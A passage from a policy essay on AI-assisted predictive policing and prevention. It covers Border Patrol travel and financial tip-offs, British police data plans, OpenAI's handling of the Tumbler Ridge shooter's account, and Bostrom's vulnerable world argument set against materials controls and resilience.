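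This sample is small, and it is biased because a programme that ends after a scandal gets more attention than one that quietly continues. Most of the successes also involved systems that only advised officials, which are easier to shut down. Several agencies replaced the systems they had lost within a few years, usually with something narrower or better documented. A limit on one programme or database can therefore stop applying when that system is replaced, while a limit on a whole kind of prediction, such as Article 5(1)(d), will still apply when the police buy new software.

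## What advanced AI changes for states that act before harm

Nearly every tool described so far scored people whom police, courts or welfare offices already had on file. Several newer systems start with everyone who drives, uses a bank or types to a chatbot, and try to pick out the few worth stopping. Supporters can claim that these systems differ from parole tables in four ways: AI can read far more messages and records than any clerk could, it may judge people by what they have done instead of which group they belong to, it makes watching everyone cheap, and a private company may now see the first sign of danger before the state does.

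### Stopped for an overnight trip

In 2022 sheriff's deputies near San Antonio, Texas, stopped Alek Schott, held him at the roadside for more than an hour and searched his car thoroughly, but found nothing. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that the US Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Its agents knew that Schott had driven down from Houston, spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border and met a female colleague there in the morning. The two had then gone to a business meeting.

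The system tracks vehicles by photographing their number plates with cameras along American roads, some of them hidden in traffic barrels. Border Patrol has added records from other agencies, private companies and local police. An algorithm flags unusual journeys, such as a quick trip to the border and back, for a person to review. Agents then tip off local police, who find a lawful excuse to stop the car. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that there are "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" under Texas traffic law.

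It is unclear how often these tips are right. A former agent in California told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", though he may have meant all his searches, not just those prompted by tips.

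A wrong tip can lead to an arrest and large legal bills. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver for a small trucking company, for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had requested the stop. The police found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars, which his supervisor said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. His employer estimates spending $20,000 on lawyers to clear the driver's name and get the trailer back.

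Border Patrol also has units that analyse financial activity and have local police stop people whom nobody suspects of a particular crime, as 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed in September 2026. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes the one case known in detail. In May an analyst in a "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team" searched law enforcement databases and saw what he called financial patterns common in the drug trade. He checked Kyle Olson's criminal history and passed the information to the Montana Highway Patrol. A sergeant stopped Olson over an obstructed number plate, and the authorities charged him with drunk or drugged driving and later with possessing marijuana with intent to sell. Olson was taking cannabis products home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed farm in California,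 according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*.

The tip was correct, since Olson had drugs in the car, but one case is little evidence of how often such tips are correct. Cushing (2026), in *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units*, explains that the programme came to light because Olson received the analyst's written account during the criminal case. Drivers whom police search and release get no such document, so the stops that become public will tend to be those where police found something. The analyst's account describes a man looking through databases and doesn't establish that AI chose Olson. Cushing writes as if software had sifted bank records in bulk, which may be true. Border Patrol would not say what financial data it uses or whether it gets warrants.

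Despite the name of these teams, someone with drugs in his car is already committing a crime. Lazaro and Rizzi (2022) point out in *Predictive analytics and governance* that "real-time prediction" sounds like a contradiction, because it can amount to describing what is happening now. Officers can search the car and see at once whether they were right, so Border Patrol's tools avoid much of the uncertainty in forecasts of violence, but they do so by examining the movements of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

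The Department of Homeland Security, which includes Border Patrol, also uses risk scores of the older kind. Tech Policy Press reports that its immigration enforcement agency uses a "Hurricane Score" and a "Risk Classification Assessment" in deciding whom to release from detention and how closely to monitor them electronically. The department does not tell these people or their lawyers the results, whereas Eric Loomis knew his scores even though he lost his case against a secret formula in Wisconsin.

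### What British police are buying

The Home Office launched PoliceAI, Britain's national police AI centre, in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. Its launch notice, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, is mostly about handling evidence from past crimes rather than forecasting. AI tools turn video, digital files and foreign-language documents into summaries and translations for detectives. In one kidnapping case, software processed 800 hours of footage in three hours. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports the centre because it makes a single body accountable for police AI. The notice also includes a commitment to independent bias tests and a public register of the tools that forces use.

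The plans for shared data have more to do with prevention. Each police force now keeps much of its information in its own systems. A new national service would let officers anywhere search these records, and approved analytical tools could run on them. In the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Bridging the gap between force data* (2026), Chief Constable Chris Todd says the service will make police "far more proactive in the prevention of crime". The official in charge of the service says the aim is not to collect more data or to build a single national platform.

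Even so, the service will bring together data from more than 50 law enforcement agencies and several government departments, according to Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans*. One aim is to include data attached to the identifier that every schoolchild receives. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say whether police would get data on all schoolchildren. Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* reports that a separate pilot in Bedfordshire uses Palantir software to build profiles of individuals by combining crime records with other intelligence, such as financial information.

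Britain's closest equivalent to the Border Patrol tool searches number-plate records for "county lines" gangs, which move drugs from cities to smaller towns. The contract notice, Stotles' *NPCC ANPR Analytics Tool*, describes how an analyst exports records from the national camera network and loads them into the tool, which picks out vehicles with unusual patterns. The analyst then writes an "intelligence pack" for local police, who can stop and search the driver. Police first tried the tool in north-west England in 2022 and extended it to two more regions in 2024. The notice mentions "significant increases" in the success rate of searches but gives no figures, so the size of the gain is unclear.

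Wilding and Hymas report in *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys* that the cameras record over 100 million vehicle locations a day. If police ran the tool on all of them and it wrongly flagged one record in a million, they would get over 100 mistaken flags a day. For now, the tool uses a small subset of the records. Todd said police may consider using it for other types of crime if the pilot succeeds. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that Britain introduced the cameras against terrorism and now uses them to enforce driving rules, which is an example of net-widening.

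In both countries, the officer who meets the driver may know little about why the car seemed suspicious. Judges often overruled risk scores, and some made good corrections because they knew facts that the tool lacked. A trooper who gets a tip about a passing car has almost no other information to weigh against it, so there is less reason to expect him to correct the system's mistakes.

### What a journey proves

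The burglar in Burgess's parole table could respond to the 76% figure only by saying he belonged to the other 24%. A person can say much more in response to evidence about his own conduct. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he will attack a particular school on Friday and asks how to get past the locks. He can tell police that he is writing a thriller, and they can check whether he has a manuscript or a gun. Criminal law already covers much of this conduct, since threats, conspiracies and attempts are crimes in themselves. If AI can find such messages among millions of harmless ones, it does something no points table could. This is the best reason to think the history of actuarial justice might be a poor guide to AI-enabled prevention.

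Schott's overnight trip was also his own conduct, but it looked suspicious only because agents believed that smugglers often make such trips and other drivers seldom do. They were still judging him as a member of a group, people who go to the border and come straight back. If one driver in a thousand is a smuggler, and smugglers are ten times as likely as other drivers to make such a trip, about 99% of the drivers who make one are innocent.

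The law professor Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations. Even eyewitness testimony counts against a suspect only because eyewitnesses are right often enough. If Schauer is correct, asking whether evidence relies on a generalisation is less useful than asking how closely the conduct is connected with the harm and whether the person gets a chance to explain it. A written plan is closely connected with an attack, and its author can say what he meant. A travel pattern is only loosely connected with smuggling, and a driver can't properly challenge that suspicion if officers hide it by citing his air freshener as the reason for the stop.

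### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself. DW reports that eight months earlier, OpenAI had found her ChatGPT account through its abuse detection systems and banned it without telling the police.

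About a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report her and decided against it, according to Fortune (2026). The company's test, which Seek Your Sounds quotes, was whether the account showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI also said it tries not to report too much, because a visit from the police can be distressing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

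The federal government's response, Bill C-34, contains no duty to report dangerous users. The government introduced it on 10 June to regulate social media and chatbots, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would make companies disclose their criteria and procedures for notifying police, and that it is uncertain whether existing law imposes any duty to notify them. British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content, and its attorney general complains that the bill lacks one, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

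With hindsight, OpenAI should have called the police. But its staff had to decide before the attack, and they presumably saw other alarming accounts whose owners never hurt anybody. Reporting all these accounts might still have been worthwhile, since a police visit is a fairly mild measure, but nobody knows what officers would have found or done eight months before the shooting.

AI companies will probably report more users to the police. A company that does not report a future killer faces lawsuits and public disgrace, while a harmless user may never learn who sent the police to his door. The same imbalance in blame makes judges and parole boards cautious. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude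 Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic reported two conversations to police within six weeks and has published no threshold for reporting.

OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. To be useful, the reports would have to include how many referred users turned out to be dangerous, how many did not, and what the police did. A company can't compile this information alone, because only the police know what happened after the referral.

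Deciding what messages mean is now harder than reading them. OpenAI's software found Van Rootselaar's account, and then people had to decide what it meant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. AI could take over more of these decisions, but it would need to learn from data on outcomes that nobody has yet collected.

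Frequent reporting might also make the warnings disappear. Former prisoners have learned not to be open in risk assessments, and people who expect a chatbot to call the police may stop confiding in it. Some would move to a model running on their own computer, which no company monitors. Others, who might have accepted a chatbot's suggestion to get help, would say nothing to anyone.

The limits courts have imposed on states don't fit this arrangement well. The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches binds the government, so a company can generally read its own users' messages and pass them on voluntarily. Gizmodo explains that American law also gives people less privacy protection for information they hand to a business, a rule dating to a 1976 case on bank records. A threshold that a company sets for itself, without a vote by any legislature, can therefore determine whom the police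 visit.

### Bostrom's black ball

A state can usually wait to act on ordinary crime until somebody breaks the law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best argument that waiting may one day be impossible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, but it can't undo an invention once it has been made.

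Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Luckily, they need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found they could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Anyone who wanted to destroy a city could then have done it with glass, metal and a battery.

His argument about such weapons goes roughly as follows:

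1. If technology keeps advancing, some discovery may make mass killing easy for one person or a small group.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it, whatever it cost them.
3. Punishment won't deter people who are willing to die, and it comes too late for their victims.
4. States today can't reliably stop individuals who act in secret.
5. So if such a discovery is made, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless states become much better at stopping people beforehand.

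Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He thinks nobody is entitled to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't assert that it contains one.

The fifth step is demanding. Suppose 100 million people could make the weapon and one in a million of them would use it, which gives 100 attackers. If the police have a 99% chance of stopping each one, their chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, and no police force comes close to that rate for any crime.

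Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculated that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global economic output.

The argument also weakens the usual objection about false alarms. Suppose the system catches nearly all 100 attackers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the roughly 100 million other people who could make the weapon. It would then flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker. Restricting 1,000 innocent people to prevent one burglary would be outrageous, but if each attack would kill a million people, refusing to restrict them would be hard to defend.

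### Errors, abuse and permanence

The stakes Bostrom describes make false alarms more tolerable, but they also make errors harder to discover, because no court could safely release the people officials had flagged in the way the Baxstrom patients were released. The size of the threat is also a forecast. Multiplying a tiny probability by a billion deaths can justify almost any measure, so the argument needs independent evidence that the technology exists or is close. Without that evidence, it supports research into possible black balls much more than it supports making people wear cameras around their necks.

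A government could also use the system for other purposes. Gizmodo cites a report that Flock Safety, a maker of number-plate readers, showed police how to use its network to monitor a political protest. Bostrom accepts that building a system of total surveillance creates this risk even if its builders don't intend to misuse it. A few of the people who run it might also belong to the small minority he fears.

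The objection from permanence is probably the most serious. The knowledge behind a black ball doesn't go away, so the surveillance could never safely end. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone turns the system into an instrument of dictatorship. Over a century, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. Past dictatorships eventually fell, but *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, argues that better surveillance and a world government could make such a regime last, because it would face fewer internal challenges and there would be no freer countries to compare it with.

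Someone who thinks a black ball is likely could accept all this and still prefer surveillance to the death of a billion people. That preference is reasonable, but only if surveillance is the only way to prevent the deaths. It also doesn't justify surveillance to prevent lesser crimes. Border Patrol's financial analysis led police to a man with cannabis edibles, and nothing in Bostrom's argument justifies watching everyone's spending to catch offenders like him.

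### Guarding materials instead of people

The harm a state should expect from attacks depends on three things:

expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × harm from each success

Watching people is meant to reduce the number of attempted attacks. Controls on materials and capabilities reduce the share that succeed, and they work without anyone knowing who the attackers are. Total harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average harm per success, so halving all three would reduce it by seven-eighths.

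The history of British household gas shows how well removing a means of harm can work. In 1963 gas from coal contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and it accounted for over 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the carbon monoxide for reasons that had little to do with suicide. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported in 1988 that total suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Many people evidently did not switch to another method. No risk score for suicide has come close to saving so many lives. The same approach might achieve less against a determined terrorist, who is more likely to look for a substitute.

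OpenAI's response to violence includes both limits for everyone and limits based on predictions about users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes new limits on what ChatGPT will reveal about the weapons used in past mass attacks and how the attackers got them. These apply to all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess who is dangerous. It is also working on stricter limits for users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. If OpenAI mistook an adult for a teenager, that adult would lose access only to some information about weapons.

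Companies that make DNA to order offer another place to apply such controls. They can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and ask for credentials when there is a match. Most matches would come from legitimate laboratories, because bioterrorists are so rare. The old lessons apply, but with milder consequences:

| Lesson of actuarial justice | When prevention targets people | When it targets materials or capabilities |
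|---|---|---|
| Most flags for rare harms are wrong | A harmless person loses privacy or liberty | A harmless buyer waits or shows a licence |
| Records reflect where officials looked | Groups under close watch get higher scores | Little bias if every order gets the same check |
| Officials fear blame for leniency | They detain too many people | They refuse too many orders |
| Powers spread | New crimes and new groups | New substances and programs |
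| Controls are hard to end | Someone must free a person called dangerous | Someone must take an item off a list |

Material controls can still do a lot of damage when they spread. Until the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, which left ordinary software less secure. Checks on orders can also turn back into judgments about people if a supplier starts refusing scientists from certain countries instead of examining what they ordered.

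Supporters of AI prevention centres say they want to avoid predicting individuals. In *The next policing revolution is preventing crime before it happens*, Gilad (2026) proposes centres that would combine data from police, hospitals, city services and businesses to spot places where danger is rising. His example is a poorly lit entertainment district where assaults peak when the bars close, after public transport has stopped. The city could run later buses and fix the lights as well as send police. Gilad insists that a warning should lead to human assessment and not label anyone a future offender.

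This is a much better plan than giving officers a list of names. Hospital records depend less on where police patrol, and a late bus helps people whether or not they would have been victims. But Gilad also wants to use vehicles "repeatedly observed near several locations" to catch burglaries early, and vehicles can be traced to their owners. Once a centre holds that data, its promise to look only at conditions is only a policy, which a frightened mayor could change. A city could make the promise more credible by giving the centre only neighbourhood totals, which are enough to plan a bus route but can't be used to follow a driver.

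Controls on materials work only if a dangerous project needs something scarce. Bostrom designed his example to expose this limit by imagining a weapon made from glass, metal and batteries, which a state can't guard the way it guards enriched uranium. AI may reduce scarcity by replacing the expertise that used to keep dangerous projects out of reach, and once a developer publishes a capable model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back. The case for watching everyone therefore depends heavily on whether a future weapon would need some rare ingredient, machine or service. Engineers and biologists should answer that question for each technology before anyone builds a system to watch everyone.

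### Reducing the damage

The last term in the formula is the harm from each successful attack, which a society can reduce without identifying the attacker or the weapon. AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They also want institutions to reform. If they are right about the pace, governments have some time to prepare for many of the dangers.

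Against an engineered virus, resilience could mean cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine. Against cyberattacks, it could mean repairing software faster and making sure hospitals can work without their computers. These measures don't lead to false accusations, and they also help when the cause is an accident or a natural outbreak, so they can be worth the money even if no terrorist ever appears. Surveillance of people has no comparable benefit if the forecast is wrong.

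Resilience has its own weaknesses. It accepts that some people will be hurt before the defences work, and its successes are as hard to see as prevention's, so politicians may cut the budget after a few quiet years. It also needs time to respond, such as the weeks in which a government can hand out masks while a virus spreads, so it can't save a city that a bomb destroys in a second. Bostrom's panopticon makes most sense against a weapon that needs nothing scarce and leaves no time to respond. Neither the drug couriers whom American and British police are looking for nor the shooting in Tumbler Ridge fits that description.
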